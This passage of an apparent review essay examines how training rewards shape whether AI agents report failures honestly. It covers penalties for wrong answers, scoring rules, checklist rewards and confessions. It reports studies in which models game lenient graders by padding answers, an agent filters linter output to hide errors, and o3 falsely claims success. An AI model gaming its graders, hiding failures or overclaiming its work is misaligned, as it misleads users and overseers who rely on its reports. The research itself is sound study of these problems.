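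In one example, Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, all wrong. They also argue that some errors begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know a birthday, but the usual grading doesn't reward that.

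They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of existing tests. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong one, a model that is right with probability q earns on average

q − k(1 − q) = (1 + k)q − k

if it answers. This exceeds 0 only when q is above k/(1 + k). The statistician's name for this is Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to decide. At k = 1 the model should answer if it is more than 50% confident, and at k = 9 if it is more than 90% confident. Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.

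The rule assumes that the grader catches every wrong answer, but a checker of agents' reports misses some. If it catches a share c of false claims and treats the rest as true, the average reward for making a claim is 1 − (1 + k)c(1 − q), and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/((1 + k)c). If the threshold is negative, the agent should always make the claim.

| Penalty k | Threshold if the checker catches all false claims | 60% | 25% |
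|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% | always claim |
| 3 | 75% | 58% | always claim |
| 9 | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| 19 | 95% | 92% | 80% |

If a developer sets k at 9 so that an agent makes a claim only when it is at least 90% confident, a checker that catches only a quarter of false claims lowers that threshold to 60%. A higher penalty can make up for a weak checker, but it has no effect on false claims that the checker never catches, such as E's claim of careful review.

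### Reinforced Hesitation

*Honesty over Accuracy* uses this reward for training under the name Reinforced Hesitation. The researchers first tested whether instructions alone would be enough. They told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would cost up to 100 points and that they could abstain. On school mathematics, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, and their error rates hardly changed as the stated penalty rose.

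They then trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. They used a different penalty for each copy, from 0 to 20, and kept the other settings almost identical.

Without a penalty, the model answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. These models abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so they had learned roughly which puzzles they would get wrong. At a penalty of 10, the model briefly abstained on nearly every puzzle, including 97% of the easy ones at step 80, but its abstention rate on easy puzzles fell to 10% by step 300.

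When trained with a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle and never recovered. Always abstaining scores 0, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20. The model trained with a penalty of 20 could have scored higher by answering the easy puzzles, but it seems to have stopped trying before it became accurate enough to gain from answering. A heavy penalty on uncheckable claims could similarly leave an agent that writes almost nothing in its reports.

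The drop in correct answers is easier to see with the larger Qwen3.5-4B on harder competition mathematics. The researchers tested each model on 2,538 problems.

| Penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The first step removed about five wrong answers in every 100 and lost one right answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed 3.5 more wrong answers but lost about 25 right ones, or seven for each error avoided. That trade makes sense if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does only five times as much.

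Users can also act on an abstention. The puzzle model trained at a penalty of 1 was right 77.5% of the time. When the researchers asked it again each time it abstained, up to 64 times, its accuracy rose to 92.5%, though it also made more errors. Similarly, a developer who reads "staging untested" knows where to look next.

### One model for different standards

A user who wants a quick summary and one who is about to release payment software need different thresholds. Training a copy of the model for each would be expensive, but a single model given the penalty in its instructions barely adapted. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the single model's abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained copies.

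He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that the training algorithm can cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers. The usual version takes the difference between each response's reward and the group's average, and divides it by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses are right and two are wrong, each right response gets a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare.

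This could also affect a mismatch penalty. If every report in a group is either an A or a B, dividing by the standard deviation would make penalties of 1.5 and 1,000 equivalent.

He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high confidence targets during training, because the penalties there become very large (99 at a target of 99%) and would otherwise dominate. With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model responded clearly to the target in its instructions. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it abstained on rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

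All of these experiments use questions with known answers, and a model can decline to answer only by saying so. In a report, an agent can avoid commitment in many other ways, such as making a vague claim. If undetermined claims get a reward of 0, "I did not check" and "retry handling is more robust" receive the same score, and a grader who likes good news will then prefer the second.

### Rewarding a stated probability

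A developer can ask the agent for the probability that a claim is true, instead of making it choose between claiming and abstaining, and score the answer with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives the best average score to an agent that states the probability it actually believes. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

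Suppose the agent believes there is a 70% chance that a timeout caused the failures. If it states 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it claims certainty, the average is 0.30, and if it states 50%, the average is 0.25. In general, when the true chance is q and the agent states p, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = q. Overconfidence and strategic hedging therefore both lose more reward than an honest "probably".

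Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from the ordinary reward for a right answer. They also tried a logarithmic rule, which is proper too but sets no limit on the penalty for a confident error. In a toy prediction task, the model trained with the logarithmic rule learned to give an answer it could recognize as invalid and state 0% confidence in it, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. The model trained with the Brier score kept trying to predict, was right 34.4% of the time and stated accurate probabilities.

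A proper scoring rule therefore supplies the right incentive, but as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, it does not guarantee that the trained model is well calibrated. When Liu and Wang combined the Brier score with a reward for correct claims, about 95% of the model's stated confidences ended up above 0.9, whether the claims were true or false. Most claims were becoming correct, so high confidence usually scored well. The training algorithm also compared whole answers that made different claims, and differences in content outweighed differences in confidence.

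They got better results by training for well-matched confidence and for accuracy separately. They first showed the model pairs of answers with the same claims, one with its confidence corrected to match the evidence, and trained it to prefer the corrected one. They then trained for accuracy, without letting that reward alter the confidence statements. After this process, a random true claim had a 0.667 chance of getting a higher confidence than a random false one, compared with 0.621 for the best version that combined the two goals and 0.541 for the original model. Guessing would give 0.5, so the confidences were still only moderately informative.

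A reward for stated beliefs can also cause the hedging it is meant to prevent. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains agents that write down what they believe before each action. One of the three scores for these stated beliefs would teach hedging if used alone. The researchers combine it with others and add a term that scores whether the agent's action fits the evidence.

### Scores need an outcome

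Nobody can calculate the Brier score until they know whether the claim was true. In that last experiment, a simulator supplied the exact belief that the evidence justified. To check "probably a timeout", a developer could rerun the three tests with a longer limit. Checking a forecast about duplicate charges would take weeks of data, and nobody will ever observe whether the agent considered every edge case.

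If undetermined claims are counted as false to fill the gap, agents learn to understate their confidence. Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true, but the logs would confirm it only half the time if it were true. The checker will mark it as supported 45% of the time, so an agent does best by stating 45%. The agent learns to predict the checker's verdict instead of whether the claim is true, and a user who reads "45%" will think the claim is more doubtful than it is. Liu and Wang partly make this compromise. When they prepared training data, they asked a model to assign a confidence of about 0.5 to claims with inconclusive evidence.

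A developer doesn't have to settle every claim, though. Investigating a random tenth of the hedged claims and multiplying their scores by ten gives the same average incentive as investigating all of them. This makes training noisier, and it works only if the agent can't predict which claims will be investigated. The agent could also still gain by shifting to claims that no investigation could settle.

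Another option is to wait for the evidence. *Gamma* (2026), a memory system for robots, checks each claim its language models make before the claim can affect the robot's plan. If the evidence doesn't yet settle a claim, the system holds it and checks it again at every step. A developer could likewise neither reward nor penalize the forecast about duplicate charges in an agent's report until the data arrive. E would get no credit for the forecast in the meantime, so the agent would have less reason to write it. But training usually needs its reward within minutes or hours, so the result of a forecast that takes weeks to settle would come too late for most runs.

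### Whether reports should contain such claims at all

One position is that reports should not contain uncheckable claims. A reader can't use "I reviewed every edge case carefully" to decide anything, and an honest agent can replace it with something checkable, such as a list of the cases it tested. That agent would lose little if the phrase were banned, and the ban would rule out a kind of claim that training could otherwise make a habit. Liu and Wang's rule, which gives −1 to an answer with too many unverifiable claims, amounts to such a ban.

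The opposing argument starts with what users want from a report. They want the facts in the log, but also a view of what went wrong and what might still break. Suppose the agent's guess about the timeout is right 70% of the time, and saves the developer 30 minutes when it is right but wastes 10 when it is wrong. Including the guess then saves 18 minutes on average. Leaving it out makes the report easier to check but less useful. It also arguably makes the report less honest, because the reader will assume the agent has no relevant suspicion when it does.

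Kalai and colleagues argue that a model should give the most useful answer in which it is sufficiently confident. This is sometimes a less specific answer, which makes a ban on vagueness harder to defend. A model that is unsure of a date but confident about the season should say "sometime in autumn", not "September 30". The paper lists hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as ways to signal uncertainty. An agent with a bad motive would hedge and leave out details in much the same way, so wording alone can't show whether a vague claim is honest. The paper's framework covers only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", and leaves subtler cases open.

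The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a checker can detect a difference between B+ and E. In B+, "which I have not confirmed" is a claim about the agent's own actions. The checker can search the log for a rerun of the three tests, and finding one would contradict the claim. The checker still can't determine whether the guess is true, but the reader knows how much weight to give it. E contains no such statement about its basis. A rule that allows judgements only when the agent says what it did and did not do to test them would keep B+ and require E to be more specific or shorter.

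Such a rule still depends on how graders treat the label. If they mark down every report that contains "not confirmed", the agent will learn to drop the guess along with the label, and B+ will turn into B or C. Protecting honest uncertainty therefore requires giving it some credit as well as exempting it from the penalty.

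## Rewarding specific and complete reports

In the payment example, the penalty on uncheckable claims made C, "I updated the retry logic", the highest-scoring reply, because C is true and contains nothing vague enough to penalize. To get the agent to write B instead, a developer has to reward what B contains or penalize what C leaves out.

A *specificity reward* encourages true detail by adding reward for each claim the evidence supports. With a *completeness reward*, the grader already has facts such as failed tests, unread files and skipped steps, and deducts reward for each one the report leaves out.

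C+, "I changed 14 lines in two files and ran 40 tests", shows how specificity and completeness rewards differ. It has as many supported claims as B, so a specificity reward scores them equally. If the grader's list contains the three failing tests and the missing staging test, C+ loses reward for omitting both and B loses nothing. The completeness reward penalizes the omissions because its list comes from the log, so an agent can't shorten the list by leaving things out of its report.

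### Building the list

Smyth and colleagues gave the judge in OverclaimBench such a list, of the files the agent had not opened, but they used the judge only to evaluate agents, not to train them. They did not give it the transcript, so it did not have to detect on its own that something was missing.

Other items can come from tool output. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes "unsurfaced errors", which are failures, timeouts, commands that end with an error code, and reverted changes that the agent's summary omits while claiming success. A program could collect these and drop any that a later successful run resolved. Comparing the user's instructions with the log shows which steps the agent skipped.

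In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, though not as an agent, to write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Before training, GPT-4o extracted a fixed list of facts from each conversation. The reward was ten times the note's F1 score, with recall measured against that list and precision against the conversation.

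On test conversations, recall rose from 64.6% to 69.2% and precision from 84.4% to 89.9%. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, their models became more accurate by saying less. The fixed list seems to have prevented that here, although nearly a third of the listed facts were still missing after training. The list also gave every fact the same weight, so including the patient's travel plans could make up for leaving out an allergy.

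### Adding the cost to the payment example

Suppose the developer keeps the mismatch penalty at 1.5 and the penalty for uncheckable claims at 0.6, and also subtracts 0.4 from any report that doesn't disclose the failing tests. C falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and B becomes the best reply at 0.3. The table shows the effect of adding the same deduction to the other rules for uncheckable claims.

| Rule for uncheckable claims | A | B | B+ | C | D | E | Best reply |
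|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | E |
| Charge for any uncheckable claim | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | B |
| Charge only if evidence was within reach | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | E |
| First uncheckable claim free | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | B, B+ and D tie |
| Attach evidence or mark as unchecked | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0 | B and B+ tie |

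The last rule works best, because it makes an honest report the best reply without punishing the honest guess in B+. Raising the penalty above 0.5 would put B ahead of A, C, D and E under every rule, even if uncheckable claims were not penalized. But the agent could then add "I reviewed every edge case carefully" to B. If the grader gave any credit for that sentence, the longer report would score higher than B, so the developer would still need a rule for uncheckable claims.

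B's lead over C is only 0.1, and it assumes that the checker always notices the omission. If the checker notices it less than 75% of the time, C's average deduction is below 0.3 and C scores higher again. The best method in the medical-note tests found 36.9% of flawed notes. At that rate, the deduction for the omission would have to exceed about 0.8 for B to stay ahead. A checker with a list of three named tests has an easier task, but it still has to decide what counts as disclosing them.

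Models can learn to exploit a lenient grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with another model grading each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Three stronger models then checked the same answers. Of the medical criteria that a weak grader newly credited, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, but with a better grader it stayed between 15% and 21%.

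The grader wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. It accepted part of what the criterion required, inferred something the answer had not stated, or accepted an answer on roughly the right topic. A checker could make all three mistakes when grading a list of failures. For example, a lenient checker might count "Retry tests need another look" as disclosure because it is on the right topic. A stricter one would require the number of failing tests and a statement that they still fail.

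### When the log misses a failure

If the three failures are missing from the log, the list is empty and C still gets 0.6, so the agent has an incentive to keep failures out of the log. It could run only the 37 tests it expects to pass, or cut a long output down to its last line. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that filtered the output of a linter, a program that looks for common mistakes in code, down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms," so no program could use it to list the remaining problems.

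If the log misses failures in more than a quarter of runs, C's average reward rises above B's 0.3. For tests, the developer can avoid this by running the whole suite after the agent stops and taking the list of failures from that run. But this may penalize the agent for failures it never saw.

A list of required checks works better than a list of observed failures. For each check, the agent must either report a result that the log supports or say that it did not run the check. An agent that filters its output then has no supported result to report, so an incomplete log no longer helps it.

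Some facts never appear in a transcript or log. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), a study of software that drafts therapists' notes from transcripts, reports that therapists observe and measure how a patient walks but don't say it aloud. A checklist built from the transcript can't include those observations. Similarly, a coding agent's log won't show that a page looks wrong on a phone unless someone opens the page on one.

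### Paying for true detail

A specificity reward is attractive for work where nobody knows what the failures are, because it doesn't need a list of them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote long answers to factual questions but was not acting as an agent.

A faster version of VeriScore counted each answer's supported claims, F, and all its claims, T, and the reward was

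F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

The first term is precision. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers, since one true claim earns 0.5 and 30 true claims earn 0.97. The second term rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 if not, which is meant to keep answers relevant. An answer in the wrong format got −1. The researchers trained one model for each setting of the weights λ and μ and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

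| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
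| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only precision raised precision by 24.7 points, and the answers contained more true claims than before. But GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's answers only 43.5% of the time, because some of the new facts had little to do with the question. Adding the reward for detail improved precision and detail further, but GPT-4o preferred these answers even less often. The model had learned to pad its answers with general statements that were easy to get right but that the reader didn't need, which raised the share of true claims.

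In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The relevance term raised the preference rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. A heavy weight on detail brought the padding back, and the model made 88% more supported claims than the original while its preference rate fell to 45.7%. The reward weights help explain this. Going from 29 to 44 supported claims adds about 0.04 to the reward (with a natural logarithm), while the fall in the preference rate subtracts less than 0.01. This comparison is rough because GPT-4o measured the preference rate, while a smaller model judged relevance in training.

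Controlling length did not solve the problem either. The researchers also trained a model to favor the more accurate of two answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The model's precision rose to 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

Every figure in this study comes from automatic graders. Chen and colleagues did no human checking, which they cite as costing an estimated $4 per answer. But they used different grader models for training and for the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the gains come from the quirks of one grader.

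### Padding under a checklist

A checklist can also encourage padding if it rewards what an answer contains but seldom penalizes anything. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Even with the stronger grader, training made the medical answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

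*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated this result and tried to fix the problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics. The usual reward is the weighted share of rubric items that the answer covers. Training with this reward made the model's answers almost four times as long. In one answer to a question about coughing, the model signed off with "Stay well! Qwen" and then answered the question several more times.

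Their remedy, called FORK, adds a score for precision:

1. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence.
2. A grader finds which units help to satisfy each rubric item. Each item has one credit, which its units share equally, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each.
3. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer.
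4. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct.
5. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and rubric coverage.

Suppose a checklist for the payment report has two items, the failing tests and the untested staging system. A report with one sentence on each and eight accurate sentences about edited files has full coverage but a precision of 20%. With coverage and precision weighted equally, its reward is 0.33. Deleting the eight sentences raises the reward to 1.

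| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Average length | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage with two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK (equal weights) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage, and judges preferred its answers 68.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the standard coverage reward. The 10.6% comparison figure in the paper's abstract is for a method that adds new rubric items during training.

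The two general criteria, that an answer should contain no padding and no false claims, barely helped. This is probably because two items in a long rubric carry little weight, and the model could more than make up for failing them by covering others. The harmonic mean of precision and coverage prevents the model from compensating in this way. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average instead, the model gave up coverage for precision, and coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%.

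The preference rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One variant of FORK only asked the grader whether each sentence was necessary. Judges preferred this variant's answers 44.0% of the time under one set of instructions and 84.6% under another. Under the second set, they preferred FORK's answers 84.8% of the time.

Rewarding coverage led to padding, so the rewards also needed a precision term. That term depends on a grader's judgement of which sentences the reader needs. The training grader agreed less with stronger models about necessity (a correlation of 0.53) than about factual correctness (0.70). The credit system is an attempt to make up for this weakness, and in a test on 40 answers it let the researchers remove 40% of the sentences with almost no loss of coverage.

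FORK would penalize an agent for mentioning a problem that the tests don't cover, because it counts any sentence that satisfies no item on the list as padding. In the study of therapists' notes, adding facts to draft notes similarly lowered their measured precision because the notes they were scored against were short, although the transcripts supported most of the additions. A developer could exempt any disclosed problem from the necessity check, but would then have to stop the agent from filling its reports with trivial problems.

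### Failures that other details can't buy back

A checklist that adds up points also lets an agent make up for omitting the most important item by mentioning others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this in medical advice. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

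That incentive shaped the model's answers during training. Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on doctor-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer about an emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Shortening the answers by 42% did not raise the score on the doctors' criteria.

Grouping the criteria helped. An answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, and lost that credit if it triggered the group's failure clause, for example by delaying urgent care. This raised the doctors' score from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing coverage, but the score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

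In the payment example, a developer could group "37 tests pass" with "three retry tests fail", so that a report giving only the passing tests would earn nothing for its test results. The failure clause could cancel the credit if the failing tests appeared only after a long list of edits. Without that clause, a report could still earn credit if it put the required facts where few readers would find them.

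### A fixed place for failures

Giving failures their own field in the report makes them harder to hide and easier to check. Yang and colleagues propose that a report state the version of the work it describes, the conditions of each check, the record that supports the result, and what nobody has verified.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested a similar form on six models through instructions rather than training. In each of 100 tasks, the model saw a tool call that had already failed, such as a crashed test run, and was asked to respond. The researchers compared ordinary instructions, an added instruction to be open about limitations, and a form with four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. People labelled all 3,600 responses.

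| Instructions | False claims of success | Invented details | Useful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Be open about limitations | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Four-field form | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The form did much better than the plain instruction, but the two differed in wording and rules as well as layout, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The false claims were also concentrated in tasks that put pressure on the model. Among the first three models tested, 85% of responses under ordinary instructions falsely claimed success when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, compared with almost none when the request was neutral.

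Every task in the benchmark contained a failure, so a model that always reported a limitation would have looked honest. An agent rewarded for completeness could learn the same habit, reporting every doubt it can think of to avoid omitting any of the failures the reward checks for.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses a reward that discourages this in a related task, in which a model reviews an agent's run and marks the steps that went wrong. On a failed run, the reward multiplies a score for catching real mistakes by a score for leaving correct steps alone, so marking every step or none earns zero. But a model that has not yet caught any mistake also gets zero on every attempt and has nothing to learn from. For this reason, 30% of the reward depends on whether the model correctly judges the run as a whole.

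## Rewarding the admission of failure

A developer can raise the credit for honest reports of failure instead of lowering the reward for misleading ones. In the payment example, Report B ("37 of 40 pass, three retry tests fail, staging untested") earns 0.3 because the grader favors good news. At 0.85 it would beat C, D and E, which earn 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the original penalty of 1.5 keeps A at 0.1. B is then the highest-scoring report on a failed task, and the developer needs neither a detector for vague claims nor a list of failures. The penalty could also be much smaller, since any value above 0.25 keeps A below B.

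### What the credit costs in effort

An agent that fixes the bug and truthfully reports 40 passing tests receives a reward of 1. With B at 0.85, an agent that fails and admits it receives almost as much, so agents have less reason to finish the work.

Suppose another round of work has a 25% chance of fixing the three tests but also produces three failed commands, each of which deducts 0.05, as in the Laguna reward. If B earns 0.3, the extra work gains 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 on average, slightly more than the 0.15 penalty. If B earns 0.85, the extra work gains less than 0.04, so the agent does better by stopping.

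This assumes that the agent reports its failures honestly. An agent that writes E whenever it fails already earns 0.8 for failing, so it has little to lose from the higher credit:

| Credit for B | Best report after a failure | Loss from failing, for an agent that always writes B | Loss from failing, for an agent that writes the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | E | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | E | 0.4 | 0.2 |
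| 0.85 | B | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The credit has to be this high only because E earns 0.8. With the deductions for omissions and uncheckable claims from the previous sections, the best misleading report earns 0.2, so B earns more than any misleading report at 0.3, and the gap to real success stays at 0.7. A developer can encourage honesty by using detectors, which make mistakes, or by raising the credit for admitting failure, which reduces the agent's motivation to succeed.

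The school mathematics experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov gives a rough idea of when a model stops answering. It gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to each reward and dividing by 1 + λ preserves their ranking and relative gaps, so a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns λ/(1 + λ) and a wrong answer earns 0. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 3, equivalent to a credit of 0.75 for admitting ignorance, and almost stopped at a penalty of about 9, equivalent to a credit of 0.9. A credit of 0.85 lies between the two, in a range they did not test.

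An agent has more reason to try than that model did, because it can work on the task first and still admit failure afterwards. Also, if the training algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, the step that He and colleagues removed, four successes and four admissions get weights of +1 and −1 however large the gap between their rewards. But if a caught false claim replaces one of the successes, its large penalty pulls the group's average below the reward for admitting failure. The successes then get 0.56 and the admissions 0.24, so training reinforces both.

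### Tasks that nobody could complete

If a task is impossible, rewarding an agent for admitting failure doesn't compete with rewarding it for success. OpenAI used impossible tasks to train gpt-5-thinking, in response to o3's false claims about its own work.

In some of the coding tasks, the agent lacked network access or the right hardware, or the job was too large. In tasks that required tools such as a web browser, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes. In others, it removed something essential from the user's request, such as the image the question was about. The model earned reward for honestly admitting that it could not complete the task. OpenAI then compared it with o3:

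| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Flawed or unanswerable questions | Recall of cases where the model should abstain | 44% | 53% |

In the coding test, gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. The three tests with the largest gains closely resemble the training tasks. The last test is broader, uses a different measure, and showed a gain of only nine points.

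An agent that cannot tell impossible tasks from hard ones may still learn to give up on both. Suppose it would solve half of the possible tasks, and it earns 1 for solving a task or for admitting failure on an impossible one, and 0 otherwise. If a quarter of the tasks that look hard are impossible, trying earns 0.375 on average and giving up earns 0.25. If half are impossible, trying earns 0.25 and giving up earns 0.5. Tasks with an obstacle that the agent can confirm, such as a missing network connection, avoid this problem.

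OpenAI's account gives no results for a copy of gpt-5-thinking without this training, and the model differs from o3 in many other ways, so comparing the two can't show how much of the improvement came from the impossible tasks. For the same reason, the later GPT-5.6 models' overclaiming on OverclaimBench doesn't show that the training failed.

### When nobody rewards admission

Many developers reward only the result of a task and rely on the model's habit of admitting failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that habit survives such training. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B by example to admit failure on a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target. They then trained it 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions.

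The 20 models solved similar shares of the puzzles, between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another test, the researchers kept the random seed and the data fixed and changed only how the computer divided up the calculations, which alters the rounding. The share of failures admitted still ranged from 19% to 85%. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models showed that large differences did not appear in every model family.

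An outcome reward can also discourage a model from admitting failure. Admissions appear only in failed attempts, which get a low reward, so the update makes the admission less likely along with the wrong answer. In a pilot experiment with three pairs of runs, Feng and colleagues excluded the words of the admission from this update, and the share of failures admitted rose by 19 percentage points on average. In larger experiments, excluding them did not reliably make the runs more alike.

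In the coding experiments, directly rewarding the model for admitting failure made it do so more often, but only if it still sometimes admitted failure when the reward was added. Developers should therefore add the reward before training removes the habit, or first restore the habit with examples.

Feng and colleagues also tried a penalty that discouraged the model from drifting away from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. This halved the variation between runs on the number puzzle, but the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In a model with 7 billion parameters, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, attempts that ended without any comment on the failure fell from 21% to 2%, and the model solved slightly more puzzles. Because the method preserves the model's existing habits, it would also preserve bad ones.

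If admission of failure varies this much between copies of a large agent, a developer who trains one copy with a new reward and one without could mistake chance variation for the effect of the reward.

### A second output judged only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting failure without shrinking the reward gap between success and failure. After the model gives its main answer, a system message (an instruction from the developer) asks for a second output, called a confession. The main answer receives its usual reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

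In the payment example, the agent could write E, earn 0.8 for it, and then earn the full confession reward by admitting that three tests fail. The admission would not lower its reward for the main answer, and the agent would still have a reason to fix the bug, because a fix would earn 0.2 more on that answer.

The confession has to contain three things:

- a list of every explicit and implicit instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied
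- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one
- a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

The judge scores the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the analysis and the coverage of the uncertainties. It doesn't need a label stating whether the model broke a rule. It rewards accounts the model supports with evidence, and OpenAI expects true accounts to be easier to support than invented ones.

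OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, using little computation and data by its standards. It then tested the model on tasks unlike the training tasks and designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over these tests, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4% of all runs. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 22% if the model broke them in 20% of runs, and about 7% if it broke them in 60%.

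Confessions don't change the incentives for the main answer, and OpenAI presents them as a way to reveal misbehaviour rather than prevent it. An agent trained with a mismatch penalty could still learn to write E for the user, who would find out about the failing tests only if the developer passed on the confession. If the developer did so and then trained the model on users' ratings of the whole exchange, admitting failure would again affect the model's other rewards.

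### The path of least resistance

A model that can trick the judge of its main answer might also trick the judge of its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), who work on confessions at OpenAI, respond in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward, even if the judge makes mistakes.

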